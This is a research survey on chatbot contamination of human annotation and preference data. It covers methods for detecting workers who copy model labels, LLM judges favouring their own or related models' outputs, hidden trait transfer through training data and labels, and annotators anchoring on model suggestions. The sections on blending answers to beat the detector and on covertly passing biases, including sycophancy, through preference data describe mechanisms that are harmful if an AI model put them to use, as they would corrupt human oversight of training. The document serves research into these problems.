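Zhang and colleagues give a strict and a weaker version of these conditions. The strict version requires that, once the requester knows its own model's answer, a worker's copied answer adds almost no information about the truth or about what other copiers wrote. If that holds, workers can't score much higher by combining their own judgement with a chatbot's than by answering honestly. The weaker version requires only that the answers of two people who don't copy share more information, beyond what the requester's model provides, than the answers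 of two copiers or of one copier and one non-copier. This is enough to protect against what the paper calls naive strategies, in which a worker thinks about some questions and copies or guesses on the rest.

In a test of both versions, five models each answered every question three times. The strict version failed because two copies had something in common that a third did not capture, even when the requester and a copier used the same model. This makes sense because a model may choose A nearly every time on one question and only slightly more often than B on another, and a single run can't distinguish these cases.

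The weaker version held much better. In 99 of 100 comparisons, two people's labels shared more information than two copiers' labels, provided that the requester used the same model as one of the copiers. The exception was GPT-4 on preference labels, where two copiers scored 0.256 on the researchers' measure of shared information and two people scored 0.225. This exception is troubling because GPT-4 was the strongest model tested and developers use preference labels to train reward models. Models have improved greatly since then, and if a model predicted people's choices more closely, their labels would share less information beyond its predictions.

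### Tests with simulated copiers

The tests used two sets of human labels. In one, workers on Mechanical Turk had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people recruited through Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of model-written answers on a five-point scale. Two ordinary annotators and two experts judged each pair.

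Neither collection records who cheated. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated the existing labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied a model on every question, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. Each group made up at most 20 percent of the workers. The researchers then measured how well each method ranked the original workers above the cheaters. The table gives the average AUC on preference labels.

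| Model that the copiers used | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | EM algorithm | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The EM algorithm, a standard method from 1979, estimates the right answers from everyone's votes, uses them to estimate how often each worker errs, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It matched or beat the new method for four of the five models. Those models' preferences probably differed enough from people's that workers who copied them looked unreliable. GPT-4's preferences were much closer to people's. Before the researchers took the requester's model into account, GPT-4's labels had more in common with human labels than two experts' labels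 had with each other. Only the conditioned score worked well at detecting workers who copied GPT-4. A simpler rule, which counts only the agreements that contradict the requester's model, reached just 0.70.

The conditioned score also rarely fails badly. With GPT-4 copiers, its 10th-percentile AUC across trials on preference labels was 0.77, while every other method's was 0.45 or lower, which is worse than guessing. It had the highest 10th-percentile AUC in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and label type. A developer who doesn't know how many workers are cheating, or how, has good reason to prefer it.

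Model answers to half of the questions were enough to beat correlated agreement in nearly every case. The method is also cheap, since at less than a cent per label, a model could answer all 10,461 preference questions for about $100.

An AUC of 0.85 is still a weak basis for dismissing a worker. As a rough guide, if the scores of honest workers and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest workers would catch about 43 percent of cheaters. Among 100 workers with ten cheaters, it would flag four or five honest people and about four cheaters. Scores based on few labels are even less reliable. In the worked example, a worker's score would have a standard error of about 0.05 after 180 labels, the average in the preference data, and about 0.14 after 20. The score is better suited to choosing whose work to review or comparing batches of data.

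Since the copiers were simulated, these figures don't show how the method performs on real ones. A real annotator might switch between chatbots or copy answers only to the difficult questions. The researchers also point out that some of the original workers may have been cheating, in which case the method was penalised for ranking them low.

### Where the method fails

Requesters often don't know which chatbot workers use, so Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker against several models and keeping the lowest score. An honest worker should score reasonably well against every model, while a copier should score badly against the one they copied from. This was the most reliable of the methods compared in their tests, but the copiers chose at random between two models, and the requester had both. If every copier used a different chatbot, they would agree with each other less, and older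 methods could identify them as outliers. The hardest case is therefore when many workers copy from a chatbot that the requester hasn't included.

Copiers score near zero, but so do workers who click at random. An honest annotator whose tastes have nothing in common with the other workers' would also score near zero, because the method assumes that workers are broadly alike. In preference labelling, that annotator might belong to a group whose views the developer particularly wants to hear. Removing everyone with a low score could reduce contamination but also make the data less representative.

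Workers who form their own view and then blend it with the chatbot's are a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that if two copied answers share anything the requester's model doesn't capture, some blend of human and chatbot answers can score higher than honest answers. In their example, a worker answers "no" only when both their own judgement and the chatbot's are "no".

Blending can raise scores even when the requester has exactly the right model. Suppose that, on the earlier questions where the model chose A, two workers check their answers against it and switch to A whenever they feel unsure. In the extreme case, they change every B that only one of them chose and keep every B that they both chose. They now agree on all questions, with A on 82 percent and B on 18 percent. Their answers to different questions match about 70 percent of the time, so they score about 0.30, compared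 with 0.18 when they worked alone. The method would rate them as better workers, although each had changed 12 percent of their answers to match the model's.

If annotators switched to the chatbot's label on a random half of the questions where they disagreed with it, their labels would follow the same pattern as those of people who copied its labels on half the questions without reading them. The score therefore can't distinguish annotators the chatbot often persuades from those who often copy it without thinking.

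Zhang and colleagues regard blending as complicated and unrealistic for people who want to save effort. That seems right for them, but Carol, the contractor who began by using a chatbot to check her own work, was doing something close to blending. Annotators who see a model's suggestion on screen can also blend without intending to cheat, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that they often adopted such suggestions.

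The method also rewards shared human mistakes. If many people hold the same misconception about a factual question that a model answers correctly, they agree with each other beyond what the model explains, and they earn credit for that agreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for subjective questions and for tasks where human experts are the standard. In preference labels, a shared bias may be a mistake or part of what the developer wants to measure, depending on what the labels are for.

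The researchers also tried a rougher version for critiques and other free text, using reviews of 500 scientific papers. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 scores for the reviewer's opinion of matters such as novelty and clarity. The researchers then removed what each review shared with an AI-written review of the same paper and compared what was left. This identified simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly, but the researchers saw plenty of room for improvement because human reviewers disagree so much. Because the method compares opinions instead of style, it could in principle avoid flagging a reviewer who only used a chatbot to polish the wording.

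### What researchers do now

Ordinary practice is far from such methods, as a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues shows. Between August 2025 and March 2026, they surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 58 had used crowdsourcing to evaluate models' outputs and 38 to train models. Overall, 44 percent had noticed workers using AI, compared with 60 percent of those with more than five years' experience. This suggests that some of the others had missed it, though experienced researchers may have run more studies. People worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, so the 44 percent is not an estimate of how common AI use is.

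The 44 researchers who had noticed AI use relied mostly on how the text read. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like style, and 28 mentioned speed. Nineteen noticed answers that were too fluent or generic, 14 noticed leftover formatting marks, and 14 noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Workers told nine of the researchers that they had used AI. With preference labels, style, fluency and formatting give no clues. Similarity is still a clue, but a company that checks labels by agreement would treat it as a sign of quality.

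Of the 44, 41 had expected AI use, and 31 of those had taken precautions. Most of the 31 gave warnings or added attention checks, and ten disabled copying and pasting. Of the ten who expected AI use but did nothing, half didn't know what to do.

Researchers who suspected AI use handled the data in several ways, and some used more than one. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 analysed them separately, and six kept them without any special treatment. Anyone who later trains a model on data from those six won't be able to tell which answers were suspect. Thirteen researchers took no action against the workers.

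Velutharambath and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they filtered their data and compare their results before and after filtering. A developer could do the same with preference labels by training one reward model on all the labels and another without those from the lowest-scoring workers, then looking at where the two disagree. If they hardly differ, the suspect labels had little effect. If they differ, the developer still has to find out whether the removed workers were copying, guessing or expressing an unusual preference, for example by asking them to explain a few of their choices in a live interview.

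## When the model that labels is related to the model being trained

The harm a copied label does depends partly on which chatbot supplied it. An annotator on an OpenAI project who asks ChatGPT which of two answers is better is probably using a close relative of the model that wrote them. This is unlikely to be rare among annotators who copy labels on such projects, since ChatGPT is so popular with crowd workers. If a model tends to rate text like its own more highly, the copied labels will reward the new model for what it already does.

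### Models judging their own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs above other texts that people judge equally good. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles, and each model then chose between its own summary and one by a person or another model. When two of the models judged each other's work, the scores they gave their own summaries added up to more than 100 percent. A difference in quality can't explain this, because if GPT-4 writes better summaries than GPT-3.5, both judges should favour GPT-4's.

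The researchers also asked each model which summary was its own, and GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. Extra training raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90 percent, and their preference for their own summaries rose along with their accuracy. This suggests that models favour their own writing because they recognise it, though the researchers accept that the correlation doesn't prove this.

A judge may also pick its own bad answer because the question is hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1 percent, which fell by only 6.8 points after the swap. Across repeats of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average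 of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

This is good news for labels, because an unsure judge's errors partly cancel out. But some favouritism remained, and on the same benchmark it grew with model size among the Qwen 2.5 models. The corrected figure was at or below zero for the three smallest models, then 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

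Those models are now old. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's staff do these tasks regularly, and examples include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The result shows that the problem has not disappeared as models improved, but it isn't clean evidence of favouritism, because a model that can't tell good research from mediocre research would make the same mistake.

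### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) extended the question from a model's own writing to the writing of related models. Developers often train a "student" model on answers from a stronger model, then use a model to judge the student. Preference leakage occurs when the judge scores the student too highly because the judge is related to the model that generated the training answers. The researchers count the judge and the generator as related if they are the same model, if one was made by further training the other or by training on its outputs, or if both belong to the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.

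In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, since that training might already have included other models' outputs. They then paired models trained on different sets of answers and had the three larger models judge each pair's responses to two sets of test questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

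Write W(i, j) for the share of comparisons that student i wins when model j is the judge. Student i learned from model i. Its excess is

excess(i) = (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i), where A(i) = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2

The leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40 percent when Gemini judges. Its average is 50 percent, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 10 points higher, so its excess is 10 / 50, or 20 percent. If Gemini's student has the same excess, the leakage score is also 20 percent. The table gives the scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

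| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator learned from the judge, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

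A score of 23.6 percent corresponds to a student winning about 62 percent of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38 percent with the other judge. The two benchmarks differ too much for the first three rows to be ranked, but leakage is clearly smaller between models that only belong to the same family.

The middle rows are the most relevant to feedback loops. In those rows, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o wrote the answers used to train a fresh Mistral model, and GPT-4o judged the result. Another pair did the same with Gemini. The judges' bias was almost as strong even with the extra model in between.

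Unlike the other pairs of generators, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 produced low average scores, −0.1 percent for Mistral and 1.7 percent for Qwen, even though each judge was the same model as one of the generators. A low score is weak evidence that a judge is fair, because the score measures only how far two judges disagree. If GPT-4o and LLaMA both gave GPT-4o's student 60 percent, the score would be zero whether they were right or shared a bias.

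Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, controlled for quality more carefully. They collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers, and compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. Qwen's answers scored 62.0 percent with the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent with the others. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adding human verdicts as a control didn't shrink the effect, although the two people who supplied them agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Comparing how each judge scored its own family and the others instead made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

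Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice as much probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in text from models in their own family, and adjusting for predictability cut the family effect by 61 percent. When Li and colleagues rewrote answers to remove the original style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Yet the judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, while a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing, where developers most need human opinions.

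### From generated answers to labels

Most of these students learned from a model's text, much as they would in a project where annotators paste in a chatbot's example answers. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew in proportion to the share of such answers in the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. If the relation is strictly proportional, a chatbot that wrote a third of the example answers would produce a leakage score of about 8 percent when it later acted as judge.

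The researchers also tested preference labels. They had each model choose between pairs of answers, then trained students on the choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. The score fell to 5.2 percent, equivalent to a student winning about 53 percent of comparisons with one judge and 47 percent with the other. Training on labels therefore passed on the judge's preferences to some extent, but far less than training on text did.

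A project could contain both kinds of contamination. If some contractors paste in ChatGPT's answers as examples, and others later copy its verdicts on the trained model's outputs, those verdicts will tend to favor what the model learned from the pasted answers. If annotators also consult ChatGPT when rating the finished model, the evaluation will look like independent confirmation that training worked.

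### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also influence another through data in which nobody could see the influence. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

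Earlier work found that this requires the teacher and student to start from the same or a very similar base model. A plausible reason is that the same weights affect both the numbers and the favourite animal, so a student that learns the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher's favourite animal. In a model with differently arranged weights, learning the numbers would not shift the favourite animal in this way.

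Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests on open models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was also fragile. In one case, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent, but reached only 12.9 percent when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in training. They could not test their explanation on OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

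Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone can pass a trait from a judge to a student. A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with an instruction saying that it loved a certain animal. The researchers calculated how much more probable the instruction made each list. They marked the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on those labels. They trained a second student with the preferred and rejected labels swapped.

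The first student favoured the judge's animal more than the second did on 82 percent of test questions for cats and 96 percent for lions, but only 52 percent for pandas. Chance would give 50 percent. So labels can carry a trait even though they contain nothing the judge wrote. A second round of training strengthened the effect when students imitated the preferred lists but weakened it under DPO, so the experiment doesn't establish that such traits build up over repeated rounds.

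An annotator who copies a label sees a chatbot's verdict, not its internal probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge choose between two lists in the usual way, the figures were 0 percent for cats, 12 percent for lions and 34 percent for pandas, all in the wrong direction. With a judge that had been trained to have a preference, the figures were 84 percent for lions but 2 percent for cats. These results give little reason to think that ordinary copied verdicts reliably pass on hidden traits.

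In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge model's scores to train a student model with reinforcement learning. The student's preferences moved towards the judge's favourite animal in 18 of 48 experimental designs. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7 percent. The effect disappeared in both designs where the researchers removed the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourites. They detected no transfer in any design when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model from the student's own family.

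They then tried judges whose instructions favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of the 12 designs showed a clear shift, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. As with the number lists, these scores came from internal probabilities, which annotators don't see.

A bias can sometimes pass from one model to another without a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using a model with a biasing instruction to select a subset of an existing preference dataset. Several different models became more sycophantic or more misaligned after training on this subset than after training on a random one. The selection was deliberate, so careless copying would not produce the same effect. The finding is more relevant to a developer who lets a model decide which human comparisons to keep.

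### The case for model labels

None of this would matter much if model labels were better than the ones they replace, and there is a good argument that they often are. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at classifying tweets and news articles, using trained annotators' labels as the standard. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average, and models have improved a lot since. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the language-model judges of 2026 show almost no position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Awuni and colleagues had found that swapping the order of two answers reversed 55 percent of their older models' verdicts.

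Developers already use AI feedback openly. If that is acceptable, it seems odd to object when an annotator gets the same label from the same chatbot. The developer overpays for the label, but the trained model might even be better as a result.

Human labels are also less reliable than the term "human gold standard" suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on 60 years of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave answers that were barely related. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped nearly a fifth of majority verdicts on harmfulness and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency skewed ratings in one direction, so hiring more people of the same kind would not average it out. A chatbot that gives the same sensible answer every time could look like an improvement on human annotators.

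This argument is strong for clear tasks with an agreed standard, such as identifying the topic of a news article. But Ghafouri and colleagues also think that people's preferences are probably stable when one answer is plainly better. Preferences are least stable on contested questions about values, where there is no agreed standard for calling a model more accurate. An unstable answer to such a question may mean that the person has no real opinion. If so, a label copied from a chatbot records the chatbot's answer and hides the person's lack of an opinion.

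Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking annotators the same question again, or in different words, to find unreliable labels. Like checks on agreement between annotators, this method would probably miss someone who copies from a consistent chatbot and flag an honest person with mixed feelings.

Model judges are less convincing on complicated work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI agent that was built to replace human evaluators and that opened and inspected finished projects as a client would. The Center concluded that human judges are still necessary.

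### Accuracy and independence

A chatbot whose labels are as accurate as people's may still be worse at correcting a related model. Suppose a chatbot labels 1,000 comparisons that each have a right answer, and it gets 900 right. The other 100 all involve one fault, such as a confident tone that covers thin content, and the chatbot picks the wrong answer every time. The model in training has the same fault. Suppose five people also label each comparison, each person is right 75 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their majority verdict is also right about 90 percent of the time.

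The people's majority verdict is also right on about 90 of the 100 comparisons that involve the fault, so training on those verdicts reduces the fault, while training on the chatbot's verdicts reinforces it, even if the chatbot is asked five times. If annotators copied some of their individual labels from the chatbot, most of the labels on those 100 comparisons would be wrong once more than a third of them were copies. This would be hard to see in overall accuracy, because the chatbot is right more often than any one annotator.

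Gilardi and colleagues also found that two runs of ChatGPT agreed with each other more often than two people did. Under this argument, that agreement shows only that the model is consistent, because a second run of the same model isn't an independent opinion.

The leakage experiments show that a judge can put dozens of models in nearly the right order and still favour its own student against a close rival. Rankings from Arena-Hard, which relies on a model judge, have a correlation of 96.7 percent with rankings based on people's votes, yet the benchmark had a leakage score of 28.7 percent, higher than AlpacaEval's. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns for similar reasons that choosing judges only by their agreement with people can hide each model's peculiarities.

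Choosing a judge from another family reduces leakage, but models from different families also make the same mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that, on the most confident errors of a judge model called Jev, about 96 percent of other models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. Those errors were probably unusually tempting, so the overlap on ordinary ones is likely lower. In the paper's own tests, all five language-model judges from 2026 showed a bias related to answer length. When the researchers changed the sentiment of an answer, some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none.

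People share biases too, as the one-sided inconsistency in Ghafouri and colleagues' data shows, so human labels are not automatically independent of one another. Their advantage is that their errors can come from outside the model's own training. This advantage is largest when the alternative is labels from a closely related model, and it disappears for any label that the annotator copied from a model.

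A developer who uses declared AI feedback can address relatedness by picking a judge from another model family, or by measuring the judge's bias and correcting for it. Li and colleagues tested several corrections on comparisons that people had labelled. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured a related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. Prompting the judge to avoid the bias left this gap at about 18 points, while calibrating its scores on a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3. When an annotator copies labels from a chatbot, the annotator chooses the chatbot and the developer doesn't know which one it was.

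## What happens when annotators see a model's suggestion first

Annotators who accept a suggested label are using the software as the developer intended, unlike those who secretly copy from a chatbot. The model labels first and people are meant to correct its mistakes, which works only if they still notice mistakes after seeing the model's answer.

### Labelling with and without suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes an experiment in which 410 Prolific workers made more than 7,000 annotations. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Workers read quotes from recorded community discussions and marked every theme that applied. Two hundred quotes came from New York conversations about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic, and another 200 came from Boston conversations before the 2021 mayoral election. The New York list had 20 labels, such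 as "Not wanting to get the virus". The task is subjective, and people who labelled the same quotes independently showed only low or moderate agreement.

Each worker took part in only one condition. These were the conditions for the New York quotes:

| Condition | What annotators saw with each quote | Average time per quote |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No suggestions | 54 seconds |
| Plain list | GPT-4's labels, after the words "Suggested tags:" | 78 seconds |
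| List naming AI | The same labels, after "Suggested tags from AI:" | 79 seconds |
| Highlighted | The same labels, already highlighted in the answer form | 66 seconds |

Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4's suggestions on the Boston quotes.

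Annotators mostly accepted the suggestions, though they were free to ignore them. Without suggestions, the majority applied 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, they applied between 81 and 87 percent, whether or not the heading mentioned AI. All five annotators agreed on 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38 percent when the form highlighted them.

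People who saw suggestions took longer, although the researchers had expected suggestions to save time. These people also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down.

Most groups that saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. A developer who gave more weight to confident annotators would therefore favour labels the model had influenced, without evidence that those annotators understood the task better.

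The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found only four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive on the list. Annotators given the plain list of suggestions found 19, which made it tied for second most common.

### A higher score for an unchanged model

The researchers then used the majority's labels as an answer key and scored GPT-4 against it. They used F1, a measure that penalises a model both for applying a label where people did not and for missing it where they did. For a single label,

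F1 = 2 × quotes that both labelled / (quotes people labelled + quotes the model labelled)

An F1 score of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose people apply a label to 10 quotes and the model applies it to 40, with five in common. The F1 score is 10 / 50, or 0.20. If seeing the model's suggestions leads people to add the label to 22 more of its 40 quotes, they now have 27 in common and the score rises to 54 / 72, or 0.75.

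The real scores changed in much the same way. The table compares GPT-4 with the majority of unaided annotators and with the majority of those who saw its plain list.

| Label | F1, unaided annotators | F1, annotators who saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
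| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The largest rise was 0.56, for health education and support. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score did not change for the one label on which GPT-4 and unaided people agreed well, and some of the largest increases were for labels on which they had agreed least. Inflated scores on those labels are especially harmful because a test is supposed to reveal such differences.

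A simpler example uses plain agreement. Suppose a model and unaided annotators agree on 60 of 100 items. The annotators then see the model's answers and accept half of the 40 that they would have disputed. Measured agreement becomes 80 percent, although the model's answers are the same as before. In general,

measured agreement = unaided agreement + acceptance rate × (1 − unaided agreement)

An acceptance rate of one half is lower than the rate in the experiment. The rise from 40 percent to between 81 and 87 percent means that the majority accepted roughly 70 to 80 percent of the suggested labels it would otherwise have left out.

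The same labels would distort a comparison with another model. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and a second model agrees with unaided annotators on 70 of the 100 items, including 28 of the 40 where the first model disagrees with them. If annotators switch to the first model's answer on 20 of those 40, the second model would on average lose 14 matches and gain six, so its score would fall from 70 to 62 percent. The first model's score would rise from 60 to 80 percent, turning the second model's 10-point lead into an 18-point deficit.

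Suggestions can have a similar effect on training data. In the earlier hypothetical, 60 percent of people preferred answer B and a chatbot usually picked A. If every annotator sees A as the suggested label, A becomes the majority label when more than one in six of the people who prefer B switch to A. A developer who supplies the suggestions can at least measure their effect by having some annotators label a random sample without them.

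### When accepting the suggestion is right

None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. The New York themes have no official answers, and people choosing among 20 labels may overlook some that apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what sentences reveal about their speakers, found that a model sometimes produced valid labels that people had missed. For example, it identified the speaker of the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as probably a vegetarian.

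Trained judges also move towards a model's verdict when they can see it. In a 2024 evaluation of systems that answer questions with citations, judges decided whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges working from scratch matched GPT-4o on 56 percent of items, while judges who saw its verdict matched it on 72 percent. The two sets of items covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap.

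An independent judge then reassessed 537 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge about a third of the time. Some of the original judges had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. So seeing GPT-4o's verdict probably helped people correct some mistakes, though this rests on one person's reassessment.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people reject bad suggestions by having 2,784 participants check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves, so they knew that four of the seven used in the results were wrong. Annotators caught 82 percent of mistyped figures and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year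 or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts, they caught only 31 percent. Errors in preference labels are more like this last kind, because annotators can't look up the right answer in a table.

Half of the annotators had to type in the right figure whenever they called a suggestion wrong, which made them less likely to reject suggestions. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy was no worse, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Neither did starting with three wrong suggestions, which might have made people more wary.

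People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. This supports including sceptics among annotators, but most of the suggestions in the test were wrong, which gave sceptics an advantage. If a model were right 95 percent of the time, their tendency to change correct answers would cause more errors.

### AI help for people who check answers

As model answers become longer and more technical, raters may be unable to judge them without help. In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that helped people find bugs by writing critiques of another model's output. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

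Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then tested which kinds of help improve fact-checking. Raters judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence level was lowest, it was right on 60.5 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for the majority of several human raters.

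The researchers therefore varied how much of the fact-checker's work raters could see for those 280 sentences. About 70 people saw each version. The table compares several of these versions with giving raters no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate: 79.3%, against 71.3% unaided | No clear change: 64.0%, against 61.5% unaided |
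| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate: 86% | Less accurate |
| Two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the version with search results and quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. Raters may learn from a quote even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The full write-up helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out.

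The researchers got the best results by using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the majority verdict of people who had seen the evidence elsewhere. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 89.3 percent when the people had no help and 87.7 percent for the AI alone.

By a later round, raters from the same pool had become better at the task, and showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy. The version that added reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate. A display that helps newcomers may therefore be useless or harmful for contractors who have done the same work for months.

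### Similar accuracy with fewer corrections

People's overall accuracy can rise even as they use less independent judgement. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. People who saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, were right 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent without help. But the model alone scored 37.7 percent. People had improved mostly by adopting its correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

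Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a starker pattern in a larger study. Its 416 raters judged 3,957 items, with tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet. Their majority verdicts were right 61.7 percent of the time, almost the same as the 62.5 percent for unaided raters. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, raters who saw its answers were right 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for unaided raters.

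In every 100 items, unaided people would have corrected about 13 of Sonnet's errors, and people who saw its candidates would have corrected about seven. The aided group made up for this by doing better where Sonnet was right. The two sets of labels are therefore nearly equal in accuracy, but the aided set is much worse for someone who employs people to catch the model's errors. The researchers caution that these comparisons between groups don't establish that the help caused the difference.

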